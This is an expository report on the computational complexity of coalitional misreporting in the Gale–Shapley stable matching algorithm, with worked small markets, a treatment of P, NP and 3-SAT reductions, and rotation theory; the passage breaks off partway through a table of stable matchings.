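# Proving that coordinated misreporting in stable matching is NP-hard, and what the proofs say about manipulation in practice

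## Stable matching, misreporting and NP-hardness

Stable matching is the problem of pairing off the members of two groups, such as new doctors and hospitals or pupils and schools, when the members of each group have ranked those of the other. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced the problem in 1962 using marriage as an example, and most later work still calls the two sides men and women, whoever the participants are. In practice, a central office collects the rankings and applies a fixed procedure, or mechanism, to them. The office knows only the rankings it receives, so a participant can sometimes get a better partner by submitting a false one. Several participants can sometimes do the same by agreeing on their false rankings in advance.

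How hard it is to determine whether a given group can gain by misreporting together depends on what kind of lie the group may tell and whether every member has to gain or only some. Deng, Shen and Tang (2015) proved in *Coalitional Permutation Manipulations in the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* that one natural version of the problem is NP-complete. In that version the liars are women, they may reorder their lists but not shorten them, and each must end up with a better man. NP-completeness means, roughly, that no fast general method exists unless fast methods also exist for many other problems for which nobody has found one. The usual way to prove such a result is to build a market from a logical formula so that the chosen women can gain by lying exactly when the formula can be made true.

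### Preference lists and stability

The stable matching problem has n men and n women. Each man has a preference list that ranks all the women from best to worst without ties, and each woman has a similar list of the men. A matching pairs each man with one woman and each woman with one man. A man and a woman form a blocking pair if they prefer each other to their assigned partners, since both would be happier if they ignored the matching and left together. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair.

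A market with three people on each side is enough to show everything needed here. This one comes from Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Manipulation and gender neutrality in stable marriage procedures*:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
| m₂ | w₂ | w₁ | w₃ |
| m₃ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
| w₁ | m₂ | m₁ | m₃ |
| w₂ | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ |
| w₃ | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ |

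Suppose the office pairs m₁ with w₃, m₂ with w₂ and m₃ with w₁. Then m₁ would rather have w₁, his first choice, and w₁ would rather have m₁ than m₃, so the two of them block. Three men and three women can pair off in six ways, and in this market four of the six have a blocking pair. The two stable matchings are

- m₁–w₁, m₂–w₂, m₃–w₃, and
- m₁–w₂, m₂–w₁, m₃–w₃.

Both matchings pair m₃ with w₃, whom the others rank low. They differ only in how they pair m₁ and m₂ with w₁ and w₂. These two men prefer the first matching, and these two women prefer the second.

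### The Gale–Shapley algorithm

Gale and Shapley, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted in 2013), proved that every market has a stable matching by giving a procedure that finds one. Each man proposes to the first woman on his list. Each woman who has received proposals provisionally keeps the man she likes best and rejects the others, and she will reject the man she has kept if someone she prefers proposes later. Every rejected man proposes to the next woman on his list. The procedure stops when every man is provisionally paired with a woman, and the pairs become final.

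In the market above, m₁ and m₃ first propose to w₁, and m₂ proposes to w₂. Since w₁ prefers m₁, she keeps him and rejects m₃. Then m₃ proposes to w₂, who rejects him because she prefers m₂, whose proposal she is holding. Finally, m₃ proposes to w₃, who accepts because she has no other offer. The procedure stops after five proposals with m₁–w₁, m₂–w₂, m₃–w₃, the first of the two stable matchings.

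The result is always stable. If a man prefers some woman to his final partner, he proposed to her earlier and she rejected him, either at once or later, for someone she liked better. A woman replaces the man she is holding only with one she prefers, so she also prefers her final partner to the man she rejected. The procedure is quick because no man proposes to the same woman twice, which limits the total to n² proposals. The order in which the men propose doesn't affect the outcome.

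When a market has several stable matchings, the algorithm finds one in which every man does at least as well as in any other. Gale and Shapley proved this by showing that no woman ever rejects a man she could have in a stable matching. The same matching is the worst stable matching for the women. Suppose some stable matching gave a woman w a man she likes less than m, her partner under the algorithm. In that matching m has a woman he likes less than w, because w is the best partner he has in any stable matching. So m and w block the matching, which means it is not stable.

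One of Gale and Shapley's examples shows how wide the gap can be. A market of three men and three women has three stable matchings: one gives each man his first choice and each woman her last, one does the reverse, and one gives everyone their second choice. If the women propose instead of the men, the result is best for every woman and worst for every man. From here on, the men propose unless otherwise stated.

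### One woman reorders her list

The women therefore have something to gain, and under the algorithm they can pursue it only by choosing whom to reject. In the small market, w₁ ends up with m₁, her second choice, although another stable matching pairs her with m₂, her first. Suppose she submits the list m₂, m₃, m₁ instead of her true list, m₂, m₁, m₃, and everyone else reports honestly.

| | Proposal | Response |
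|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₁ to w₁ | w₁ holds m₁ |
| 2 | m₂ to w₂ | w₂ holds m₂ |
| 3 | m₃ to w₁ | w₁ takes m₃ and rejects m₁ |
| 4 | m₁ to w₂ | w₂ takes m₁ and rejects m₂ |
| 5 | m₂ to w₁ | w₁ takes m₂ and rejects m₃ |
| 6 | m₃ to w₂ | w₂ keeps m₁ and rejects m₃ |
| 7 | m₃ to w₃ | w₃ holds m₃ |

The lie has an effect at one point only, the third proposal, where w₁ gives up a man she likes for one she likes less. That looks like a mistake, but it sends m₁ to w₂, which dislodges m₂, who then comes to w₁. She ends with her first choice. So does w₂, who did nothing but tell the truth. The cost falls on m₁ and m₂, each of whom drops from his first choice to his second. The outcome is the second stable matching from the list above, so it has no blocking pair even when one judges it by the true preferences and not by the false list. (A cycle of partners shifting by one place, as m₁ and m₂ do here, is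 the simplest case of what the literature calls a rotation.)

Pini and colleagues write that w₂ could not have done the same because she receives only one proposal when everyone is honest. This seems to be a mistake, since she receives two, first from m₂ and then from m₃ after w₁ rejects him. If w₂ reports m₁, m₃, m₂, she rejects m₂ in favour of m₃. Then m₂ proposes to w₁, who drops m₁ for him, and m₁ proposes to w₂, who gets her first choice. But w₃ really could not have done the same, because she receives only one proposal, at the very end, and so has nobody to reject.

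### Who can gain by lying

No mechanism that always returns a stable matching can fix this. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no such mechanism makes truthful reporting the best choice for every participant, whatever the others report. His proof uses a market of three men and three women with exactly two stable matchings, one better for the men and one better for the women. The market above has the same structure, so his argument also applies to it.

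Under any stable mechanism, someone in this example can gain by misreporting when everyone else is honest. If everyone reports honestly, the mechanism must return one of the two stable matchings. If it returns the men's favourite, w₁ can report m₂, m₃, m₁ as before. The women's favourite is then the only stable matching, so the mechanism must return it, and w₁ gains. If the mechanism instead returns the women's favourite when everyone is honest, m₁ can report w₁, w₃, w₂. The men's favourite is then the only stable matching, and m₁ gets w₁ instead of w₂.

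The theorem doesn't identify who can gain by lying, which depends on the mechanism. Roth also proved that when the men propose, no man can gain by misreporting, whatever lists the others submit. Women can still gain by lying, but never by misstating their first choice. In the two lies above, w₁ and w₂ each keep their true first choice and change only the order below it.

Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, had reached the result about single men independently, and they extended it to groups. If several men agree on false lists while everybody else is honest, they cannot all get better partners. The word "all" matters. Dubins and Freedman at first expected something stronger, that whenever one liar gains another must lose, until Gale sent them a counterexample. In marriage terms it has three men, A, B and C, and three women, U, V and W:

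- A ranks U, V, W; B ranks V, U, W; C ranks V, W, U.
- U ranks B, A, C; V ranks A, C, B; the list of W makes no difference.

If everyone is honest, V rejects B when C proposes to her. B then takes U from A, A takes V from C, and C ends up with W. If C lists W first instead, the three men propose to three different women and the procedure stops at once. C still gets W, but B moves up from U to V, and A, who was not part of any agreement, moves up from V to U. C's lie helps his friend without hurting C, so a group of men can gain in the weak sense that some members do better and none does worse.

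There is no such theorem for women. In the small market, w₁ and w₂ can both move from their second choice to their first, so a group of women can all gain strictly. That is why the liars in the hardness proofs are usually women. Even if no stable mechanism can prevent lying, a lie that works might be hard to compute. Pini and colleagues trace this idea to voting theory, where Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed computational difficulty as a defence for voting rules that strategic voters can always manipulate in principle.

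### Decision problems, P and NP

Complexity theory defines "hard to compute" mostly in terms of decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer. An example is "Does w₁ have a false list that gets her someone better than m₁?" Asking for w₁'s best false list is not a decision problem, because its answer is a list. A particular input to the question is called an instance. For the group version, an instance consists of everyone's true preference lists and the names of the women who may lie.

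The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Deciding whether w₁ gets m₂ if everyone is honest is in P, because one can run the Gale–Shapley algorithm and check the resulting matching.

NP (short for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "not polynomial") is the class of decision problems in which every yes answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time. The question whether a group of women can all gain by reordering their lists is in NP, and the certificate is the set of false lists. It can be checked by running the matching algorithm on the true lists and on the false ones, then comparing the women's partners. NP doesn't require a certificate when the answer is no. Showing that no set of false lists works might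 mean going through all of them. With ten men, each woman can order her list in 3,628,800 ways, so two women have about 13 trillion combinations between them.

But a large number of possibilities does not make a problem hard. Ten men and ten women can also pair off in 3,628,800 ways, and the Gale–Shapley algorithm finds a stable matching with at most a hundred proposals. Hardness has to mean that no such shortcut exists, and nobody knows how to prove that for any problem in NP. Every problem in P is also in NP, since one can check a yes answer by solving the problem again. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, and Jeff Erickson's textbook chapter *NP-Hardness* calls this perhaps the most important unanswered question in theoretical computer science.

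A reduction can prove that one problem is at least as hard as another. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same yes-or-no answer. The University of Basel lecture notes *Proving NP-Completeness* give the standard definitions, under which a problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

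### 3-SAT

NP-hardness is defined in terms of every problem in NP, so the first proof that a problem is NP-hard had to cover them all from first principles. Cook gave such a proof for problems about logical formulas in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), and Leonid Levin independently proved the corresponding theorem. Cook took an arbitrary computation of the kind that defines NP and wrote one long formula stating the conditions for it to run correctly and end in acceptance: at each step the machine is in exactly one state, each square of its tape holds exactly one symbol, and so on. Some assignment of truth values to the variables makes the formula true exactly when the computation can accept its input.

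The version of the problem that later proofs find most convenient is 3-SAT. Its formulas contain variables, each of which is either true or false. A literal is a variable x or its negation ¬x, and a clause is three literals joined by "or". The formula joins its clauses by "and", so an assignment of truth values has to make at least one literal true in every clause. Here is a formula with two clauses:

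(x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z)

If x and y are true and z is false, the first clause is true but all three literals of the second are false, so the formula is false. Changing y to false makes the formula true, because x still satisfies the first clause and ¬y now satisfies the second. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true, and 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a given formula is satisfiable.

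This example is easy, since each clause excludes only one of the eight possible assignments and six remain. The problem gets harder when many clauses share many variables, because a value that satisfies one clause can make another impossible to satisfy. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 10³⁰. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, so 3-SAT is in NP. It is also NP-hard. Cook's paper already covers a three-literal form, but with a looser notion of reduction that allows many queries to the target problem. The University of Illinois lecture slide *Karp reduction* credits Richard Karp with a 1972 proof for the stricter notion used here, which allows only a single translation that preserves the answer.

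### Which way the reduction must run

Cook and Karp's work showed that every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT. To prove that group manipulation is NP-hard, it is therefore enough to reduce 3-SAT to it, since the two reductions can be carried out one after the other. The reduction must turn any formula into a market with a specified group of women who can gain by lying if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Anyone with a fast method for finding profitable lies could then decide 3-SAT quickly by building the market and applying the method to it.

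To prove that manipulation is NP-hard, one has to reduce a problem already known to be hard, such as 3-SAT, to manipulation. People often get the direction wrong, perhaps because "reducing a problem to 3-SAT" sounds like showing that it is as hard as 3-SAT. Suppose someone translates every market into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the women can gain. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would then solve the manipulation problem, so manipulation is no harder than 3-SAT, but it could still be very easy. Every problem in P has a translation of this kind. For example, to translate the question whether w₁ gets m₂ when everyone is honest, we can run the Gale–Shapley algorithm and write down a fixed satisfiable formula, such as the two-clause one above, if the answer is yes, and a fixed unsatisfiable one if it is no. This is a correct reduction to 3-SAT, yet the original question takes at most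 n² proposals to settle. Sheldon (2018), in *Reductions and NP-Completeness*, gives the general rule: if Y reduces to X, then a fast algorithm for X yields one for Y, and if Y has no fast algorithm, neither has X. In a hardness proof for manipulation, Y is the problem already known to be hard and X is manipulation.

The requirement that the translation take polynomial time matters for a similar reason. Without it, the translator could determine whether the formula is satisfiable by trying every assignment, then output one of two ready-made markets. The construction has to produce the market without first determining whether the formula is satisfiable. The "if and only if" has two halves that need separate proofs. The easier half usually starts from a satisfying assignment and reads off false lists that work. The other half requires showing that no set of false lists lets the women gain when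 the formula is unsatisfiable.

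## Stating the manipulation problem: which versions are easy and which are hard

The question "Can this group gain by lying together?" is too vague to prove anything about. Some versions of it can be answered with two runs of the Gale–Shapley algorithm, while others are NP-complete. The difference can depend on whether a woman may leave names off her list.

### What has to be fixed first

Versions of the manipulation problem differ in who lies and which mechanism produces the matching. The liars are usually women, since a group of men can never all gain by lying, but a man can also lie on a woman's behalf. This report considers only the men-proposing algorithm. Pini and colleagues built another stable mechanism under which manipulation is NP-hard even for a single liar.

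Versions of the problem also differ in which lists the office accepts. If it requires complete lists, a liar can only submit a permutation, which reorders the names. If it accepts incomplete lists, she can also submit a truncation, which keeps the true order but declares everyone below some point unacceptable. The Chinese university leagues that prompted the work of Deng and colleagues could move applicants up by adding to their scores but could not remove anyone, so permutations are the natural model for them.

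"Gain" has several meanings. For one liar, the question is how good a partner she can get. A coalition may aim for a weak gain, where some members do better and none does worse, or a strict gain, where all of them do better. One can also specify a complete matching in advance and ask whether the coalition can bring it about. In *Sisterhood in the Gale-Shapley Matching Algorithm*, Gonczarowski and Friedgut (2013) proved that if no lying woman ends up worse off, then no honest woman does either, and no man ends up better off.

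The algorithm always produces a matching that is stable under the lists it receives, but those lists may be false. Some versions of the problem also require the matching to be truly stable, meaning that it has no blocking pair under the true preferences.

Finally, the complexity results below assume that the liars know everyone's true list and that everyone else reports honestly. This is unrealistic, but it favours the liars, so if the problem is still hard, their ignorance is not the reason. Coles and Shorrer (2013) study a woman who does not know the other lists. They start from Roth and Rothblum's result that, in certain symmetric settings of this kind, she does best to submit some truncation of her true list.

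With n people on each side, the main versions compare as follows.

| Who lies | Lists allowed | Aim | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman | Truncations | Best partner she can get | Polynomial |
| One woman | Permutations | Best partner she can get | Polynomial, about n³ steps |
| Group of women | Any incomplete lists | Strict gain, truly stable | Polynomial |
| Group of women | Permutations | A given complete matching | Polynomial, about n² steps |
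| Group of women | Permutations | Weak gain, truly stable | Polynomial, about n⁶ steps |
| **Group of women** | **Permutations** | **Strict gain, truly stable** | **NP-complete** |
| Group of men | Permutations | Strict gain | Impossible |
| Group of men | Permutations | Weak gain | Polynomial |
| One man | Permutations | Help one woman or all women at no cost to himself | Polynomial |
| One man and one woman | Permutations | Help the woman at no cost to the man | Polynomial |

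### One woman

A market of four men and four women from Deng and colleagues is enough to show most of the differences.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | w₁ | w₄ | w₂ | w₃ |
| m₂ | w₁ | w₃ | w₂ | w₄ |
| m₃ | w₂ | w₃ | w₁ | w₄ |
| m₄ | w₂ | w₄ | w₁ | w₃ |
| w₁ | m₃ | m₂ | m₁ | m₄ |
| w₂ | m₁ | m₄ | m₃ | m₂ |
| w₃ | m₂ | m₃ | m₁ | m₄ |
| w₄ | m₄ | m₁ | m₃ | m₂ |

If everyone is honest, m₁ and m₂ propose to w₁, who keeps m₂, and m₃ and m₄ propose to w₂, who keeps m₄. The rejected men, m₁ and m₃, then propose to w₄ and w₃ respectively, and the procedure stops after six proposals. Every woman gets her second choice. But the women all have different first choices, so the matching m₁–w₂, m₂–w₃, m₃–w₁, m₄–w₄ gives each of them her favourite. This matching is also stable, since no woman prefers another man to her partner.

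A woman's best stable partner is the man she most prefers among her partners in all matchings that are stable under the true preferences. In this example he is her first choice, and in general the algorithm finds him when the women propose. If the office accepts incomplete lists, a woman can always get him by cutting her list just below his name. Suppose w₃ reports that only m₂ is acceptable. She then rejects m₃ when he proposes, so he proposes to w₁, who leaves m₂ for him. Finally, m₂ proposes to w₃, who accepts.

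Shen, Tang and Deng (2018), in *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, give an argument that explains why this never fails:

1. The matching that is best for the women stays stable after the cut, because her partner in it is still on her list.
2. Everyone has a partner in that matching. Roth proved in 1986 that the same people are single in every stable matching of a market, so she has a partner in whatever matching the algorithm returns. He is on her shortened list, which means he is at least as good as her best stable partner.
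3. The returned matching is truly stable. If she and some man blocked it under the true lists, she would prefer him to her partner, so he would be above the cut and the two would block it under the submitted lists as well. In a truly stable matching she can't do better than her best stable partner, so that is who she has.

Permuting a complete list is a weaker form of manipulation. If w₃ has to submit a complete list, she cannot improve her match, because under honest reports she receives only one proposal, from m₃, and has no one else to keep in his place. Teo, Sethuraman and Tan (2001), in *Gale-Shapley Stable Marriage Problem Revisited*, showed that a woman who can only permute her list cannot always get her best stable partner. In their simulations, she could rarely gain at all.

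They also found a fast way to compute the best partner she can get, which is less obvious than for truncations because there are n! lists to consider. *Stable Nash Equilibria in the Gale-Shapley Matching Game* (Gupta, Iwama and Miyazaki, 2015) describes essentially the same algorithm. It moves the first man who proposes to her to the top of her list and runs Gale–Shapley. She keeps him and rejects everyone who proposes later, but she could have matched with any of those later men by submitting a different list. The algorithm then moves each new man to the top in turn, with the earlier ones below him, reruns Gale–Shapley and records who proposes after him. It stops when no new men appear. Each man needs at most one run of about n² steps, so the total is about n³.

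Suppose the men propose one at a time, lowest number first. The first proposal to w₁ comes from m₁. If she puts him at the top of her list, m₂ and later m₃ also propose to her, and she rejects them. If she puts m₂ or m₃ at the top instead, no other man proposes to her. So she can get m₁, m₂ or m₃, and she likes m₃ best. She gets him by submitting the list m₃, m₁, m₂, m₄, which is her true list with m₁ and m₂ swapped.

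Her list affects the run only through the proposals she accepts or rejects, so where she ranks men who never propose makes no difference, and the search can skip most lists. Gupta and colleagues proved that the method finds every man she can get by permuting her list, not only the best one, and that all false lists that get her the same man lead to the same matching for everyone else.

If only one woman lies, and she gets the best partner she can by lying, the resulting matching is stable under everyone's true preferences. Deng and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Everyone else is honest, so any blocking pair must consist of her and some man m. He prefers her to his partner, so he proposed to her and she rejected him. If she had put him at the top of her false list, she would have kept him, so her lie did not get her the best partner she could have had.

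### When two lies spoil each other

The other woman with two proposals to choose between, w₂, has a profitable lie of her own. If she swaps m₃ and m₄, she keeps m₃ and rejects m₄. Then m₄ takes w₄ from m₁, and m₁ comes to w₂, whose favourite he is. Each swap works when its author is the only liar. Here is what happens when both women try it at once:

| False lists | w₁ gets | w₂ gets | w₃ gets | w₄ gets |
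|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | m₂ (second) | m₄ (second) | m₃ (second) | m₁ (second) |
| w₁ swaps m₁ and m₂ | m₃ (first) | m₄ (second) | m₂ (first) | m₁ (second) |
| w₂ swaps m₃ and m₄ | m₂ (second) | m₁ (first) | m₃ (second) | m₄ (first) |
| Both swap | m₁ (third) | m₃ (third) | m₂ (first) | m₄ (first) |

Both liars drop to their third choice, while the two honest women get their first. Each lie fails because it relies on the other woman rejecting a man she would reject if she were honest. For w₁'s lie to work, m₃ must propose to w₃ and lose out to m₂, so that he then proposes to w₁. He proposes to w₃ only if w₂ rejects him, but once w₂ swaps, she keeps him. Similarly, w₂'s lie needs m₁ to propose to her, but w₁ keeps him after her own swap.

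A cleverer pair of permutations would not help them either. For w₁ and w₂ both to gain, w₁ must get m₃ and w₂ must get m₁. Suppose m₂ then gets w₃ and m₄ gets w₄. Each man proposes to every woman he ranks above his final partner, so one can read the proposals off the lists:

- w₁ hears from m₁, m₂ and m₃
- w₂ hears from m₁, m₃ and m₄
- w₃ hears from m₂ and m₃
- w₄ hears from m₁ and m₄

If both women gained, every woman would have at least two proposals. With complete lists, however, at least one woman gets exactly one, because a woman who has received a proposal always holds someone, and the procedure stops as soon as the last woman receives her first. Pairing m₂ with w₄ and m₄ with w₃ instead only adds proposals, so no reordering lets both women gain, even if w₃ and w₄ lie too.

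With truncations the conflict disappears. Let w₁ list only m₃ and w₂ only m₁. In the first round they reject all four men. Then m₁ and m₄ propose to w₄, who keeps m₄, while m₂ and m₃ propose to w₃, who keeps m₂. Finally, m₁ proposes to w₂ and m₃ to w₁. After ten proposals every woman has her first choice. Truncation works here because a woman can reject all her proposers, and the procedure continues while she waits. If she could only permute her list, she could reject one man only by keeping another, who may be the man her ally needs.

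This holds in every market. The three-step argument for one woman also works when several women cut their lists at once, each below her own best stable partner. Shen and colleagues conclude that every member of any coalition gets her best stable partner this way, the same man she would get by lying alone, so the members have nothing to negotiate. Gale and Marilda Sotomayor had proved this in 1985 for the case where all the women truncate, and Shen and colleagues extended the result to arbitrary subsets. Women who submit more elaborate incomplete lists can't produce any truly stable matching that they couldn't produce with truncations. If incomplete lists are allowed and the outcome must be truly stable, the strict-gain question can therefore be answered by running the algorithm twice, once with the men proposing and once with the women proposing. The answer is yes exactly when every member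 has a different partner in the two results.

Nor can any subgroup of the liars then change their lists again so that all of them do better still. Some of them may manage it with the help of a friend who gains nothing, as Shen and colleagues show with a small market of incomplete lists:

- m₁ ranks w₁, w₃, w₂; m₂ ranks w₂, w₁; m₃ accepts only w₃.
- w₁ ranks m₂, m₁; w₂ ranks m₁, m₂; w₃ ranks m₁, m₃.

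The only stable matching gives each man his first choice. But if w₁ lists only m₂, w₂ lists only m₁, and w₃ pretends that m₁ is unacceptable, then w₁ and w₂ get their favourites and w₃ still gets m₃. This outcome isn't stable under the true preferences, because m₁ and w₃ prefer each other to their partners. Shen and colleagues give a test for opportunities of this kind that takes about n⁴ steps, so this version is also easy.

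### Men who lie for others

A group of men can gain only in the weak sense, and Huang (2006), in *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm*, worked out exactly how. His example has men A to E and women a to e. Under honest reports B gets d and D gets b, although B's first choice is b and D's is d. They can't swap because other men propose to b and d on their way down their lists. Both A and E would take b from B, and E would take d from D. So A moves b below his eventual partner, e, and E moves b and d below his eventual partner, c. B and D, who report honestly, then keep their first choices, while A and E end up with the same women as before.

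Huang calls the men who exchange partners the cabal and the men who get out of their way the accomplices. He proved that such a scheme is the only way for some men to gain without any liar losing, and that every scheme needs at least one accomplice who could never gain from any such scheme. No lottery over schemes gives every liar a chance of a better partner without exposing someone to a loss. Finding a scheme is easy, though. Suppose a graph has an arrow from each man to every man whose partner he would prefer to his own. A cycle of arrows is a possible cabal, and a standard algorithm finds all the men on cycles in time proportional to the size of the graph.

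A man can also lie to help a woman. *Two for One & One for All* (Hosseini, Umar and Vaish, 2022) builds on a 2021 paper by Hosseini and co-authors in which one man, again called an accomplice, changes his list for one woman's benefit without getting a worse partner himself. The best such list is easy to find because it moves only one woman up, so one can try each woman in turn.

*Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets* (Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak, 2025) shows how this works in a market of five men and five women. When everyone reports honestly, m₃, m₄ and m₅ are matched with w₃, w₄ and w₅ respectively. The list of m₃ begins w₁, w₃, w₄, and w₁ rejects him. If he moves w₄ above w₃, he proposes to w₄ next, and she drops m₄, whom she ranks last. Then m₄ proposes to w₅, who ranks him first and drops m₅. Next, m₅ proposes to w₄, who ranks him first and drops m₃. Finally, m₃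 proposes to w₃ and gets the same partner as under honest reports, while w₄ gets her first choice instead of her last.

Hosseini and colleagues extended this to two other cases. In the first, the man and the woman both lie for her benefit, and she may get her first choice in markets where neither could have helped her alone. The outcome need not be stable under the true preferences. The best pair of lists can still be found in polynomial time, because it is enough to consider lists in which she moves two men to the top and he moves up at most two women, one of them his original partner. In the second, one man lies to help all the women at once. He may have to move several women up, but his best list can also be found in polynomial time, and its outcome is stable under the true preferences.

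The 2025 paper treats the one-man, one-woman version as a game among many such pairs, each reacting to the others. If the pairs start from honest lists and the men only move women up, each step helps at least one woman and hurts none. The process therefore reaches an equilibrium, where no pair can improve further, after at most n² steps. This equilibrium is stable under the true preferences, but others may not be. If m₃ in the example had also moved w₁ below w₃, the same pair could not improve further, yet m₃ and w₁ would block the result.

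### The version that is hard

The remaining case is a coalition of women who must submit complete lists. Deng and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm for weak gains. It finds a truly stable outcome within the coalition's reach that no other such outcome improves on for one member without hurting another. Strict gains may be much harder to find, because a huge number of outcomes may have this property, each favouring different members.

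The four-by-four market already has two such outcomes, one that favours w₁ and one that favours w₂. Suppose we put 20 copies of it side by side, with everyone ranking the people in other copies last, and the coalition consists of w₁ and w₂ from every copy. Each copy offers the same choice independently, so there are 2²⁰ outcomes, over a million, none of which is better for the whole coalition than another. An algorithm for weak gains can stop at any of them. If the coalition also had members whose gains depended on these choices, a strict gain would require a combination that suits all of them at once.

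The hard cases lie between two easy extremes. A coalition of one is easy by the method of Teo and colleagues. A coalition of all the women is easy because they can never all gain if they must submit complete lists and the outcome must be stable under the true preferences. Suppose they did all gain. In any run with complete lists, some woman w receives exactly one proposal. The man she had under honest reports would now have a different partner, whom he likes less, because no truly stable matching gives a man a better partner than honest reports do. He must therefore have proposed to w and been rejected. Since w also received a proposal from her new partner, she received at least two, which is a contradiction. If the women can truncate their lists, however, they can all get their best stable partners.

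True stability is a real restriction, as another example from Deng and colleagues shows:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | w₁ | w₅ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
| m₂ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₅ | w₄ |
| m₃ | w₃ | w₁ | w₂ | w₄ | w₅ |
| m₄ | w₃ | w₄ | w₁ | w₂ | w₅ |
| m₅ | w₅ | w₁ | w₄ | w₂ | w₃ |
| w₁ | m₃ | m₅ | m₁ | m₂ | m₄ |
| w₂ | m₅ | m₃ | m₁ | m₂ | m₄ |
| w₃ | m₁ | m₃ | m₄ | m₂ | m₅ |
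| w₄ | m₄ | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | m₅ |
| w₅ | m₂ | m₅ | m₁ | m₃ | m₄ |

Honest reports pair each man with the woman of the same number. The coalition is w₁ and w₃. If w₁ reports m₅, m₁, m₂, m₃, m₄ and w₃ reports m₁, m₄, m₃, m₂, m₅, both strictly gain: w₁ gets m₅ instead of m₁, and w₃ gets m₁ instead of m₃. But w₁ has to turn down her true favourite, m₃, who ends up with w₂ although he prefers w₁, so m₃ and w₁ block the matching. The only truly stable matching in which both w₁ and w₃ gain gives every woman her first choice. It would require at least two proposals to each woman, so no permutations can produce it. This coalition can therefore succeed only if the outcome doesn't have to be truly stable.

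The plan also gives w₁ a reason to break it. If she goes back to her honest list while w₃ keeps to the agreement, w₁ gets m₃ and w₃ gets m₄, whom she likes less than the man she would have had if no one had lied. Deng and colleagues give this risk as a reason for requiring true stability, since their university leagues cannot enforce such agreements.

The problem they proved NP-complete is then the following.

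**Given:** complete, strict true preference lists for n men and n women, and a set L of women.

The women in L may reorder their preference lists, while everyone else reports honestly. The question is whether they can make the men-proposing Gale–Shapley algorithm return a matching that is stable under the true preferences and gives each of them a man she truly prefers to the partner she gets when everyone reports honestly.

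The false lists are again the certificate that puts the problem in NP. The outcome must now be stable under the true preferences, so verifying the certificate also means checking that none of the n² possible pairs blocks under those preferences.

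## Testing which matchings a coalition can reach

A coalition that wants a strict gain needs a truly stable matching that it can reach. Rotations describe all the truly stable matchings without listing them, and the suitor graph shows whether a coalition can reach a given matching. The polynomial algorithm for weak gains and the proof that strict gain is NP-complete both combine these two tools.

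### Rotations

In the four-by-four market above, honest reports lead to m₁–w₄, m₂–w₁, m₃–w₃, m₄–w₂. If m₁ had to leave w₄, the next woman on his list would be w₂, who prefers him to her current partner, m₄. If she takes m₁, then m₄ has to move on to the next woman on his list, w₄, who prefers him to m₁. So m₁ and m₄ can exchange partners, and both women gain. This exchange is called a rotation. In a second rotation, m₂ and m₃ can exchange w₁ and w₃.

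In any truly stable matching, a man's next woman is the first woman below his partner on his list who prefers him to her own partner. A rotation is a cyclic list of matched pairs (m₀, w₀), (m₁, w₁), …, (mᵣ₋₁, wᵣ₋₁) in which each man's next woman is the partner of the man after him, and the last man's next woman is w₀. Eliminating the rotation means moving every man in it to his next woman.

The new matching is also stable. Every woman in the rotation gets a man she prefers and the other women keep their partners, so no woman becomes more willing to leave her partner for another man. Each man in the rotation gets a worse partner, but every woman he ranks between his old and new partners already has someone she prefers to him.

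Every truly stable matching except the women's favourite has at least one rotation, so eliminating one rotation after another leads from the men's favourite to the women's favourite. *Bridging the Gap Between Stable Marriage and Stable Roommates* (Cheng and Rosenbaum, 2026) summarises the standard theory, in which there may be many routes, but every route uses the same rotations, each exactly once. The n men can take at most n(n − 1) steps down their lists in total, and each rotation uses at least two of them, so there are at most n(n − 1)/2 rotations.

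Some rotations become available only after others. In Gale and Shapley's market with three stable matchings, one rotation moves all three men from their first choices to their second, and another can then move them from their second to their third.

A rotation may also have to come after one that involves entirely different people. Suppose m₁ is matched to w₁, m₂ is matched to w₂, and both women would like to exchange partners. But m₁ ranks a third woman, w₃, between w₁ and w₂, and w₃ prefers him to her current partner. If the exchange went ahead, m₁ and w₃ would block the result. The exchange becomes possible only after another rotation has given w₃ someone she prefers to m₁.

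Deng and colleagues' formal definition of precedence does not cover this case, because it links two rotations only through a man they share. Under Cheng and Rosenbaum's definition, which covers both cases, one rotation precedes another if it comes earlier on every route from the men's favourite matching to the women's favourite.

A set of rotations is closed if it contains every predecessor of each of its members. Robert Irving and Paul Leather proved in 1986 that closed sets and stable matchings correspond one to one. The matching for a closed set is reached by starting from the men's favourite stable matching and eliminating the set's rotations in any order that respects precedence.

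The four-by-four market has two rotations. Let R₁ be the exchange between m₂ and m₃, which gives w₁ her first choice, and let R₂ be the exchange between m₁ and m₄, which does the same for w₂. Neither precedes the other, so every set of them is closed, and the market has four stable matchings:

| Rotations eliminated | Matching | Women who get their first choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | m₁–w₄, m₂–w₁, m₃–w₃, m₄–w₂ | None |
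| R₁ | m₁–w₄, m₂–w₃, m₃–w₁, m₄–w₂ | w₁ and w₃ |
| R₂ | m₁–w₂, m₂–w₁, m₃–w₃, m₄–w₄ | w₂ and w₄ |
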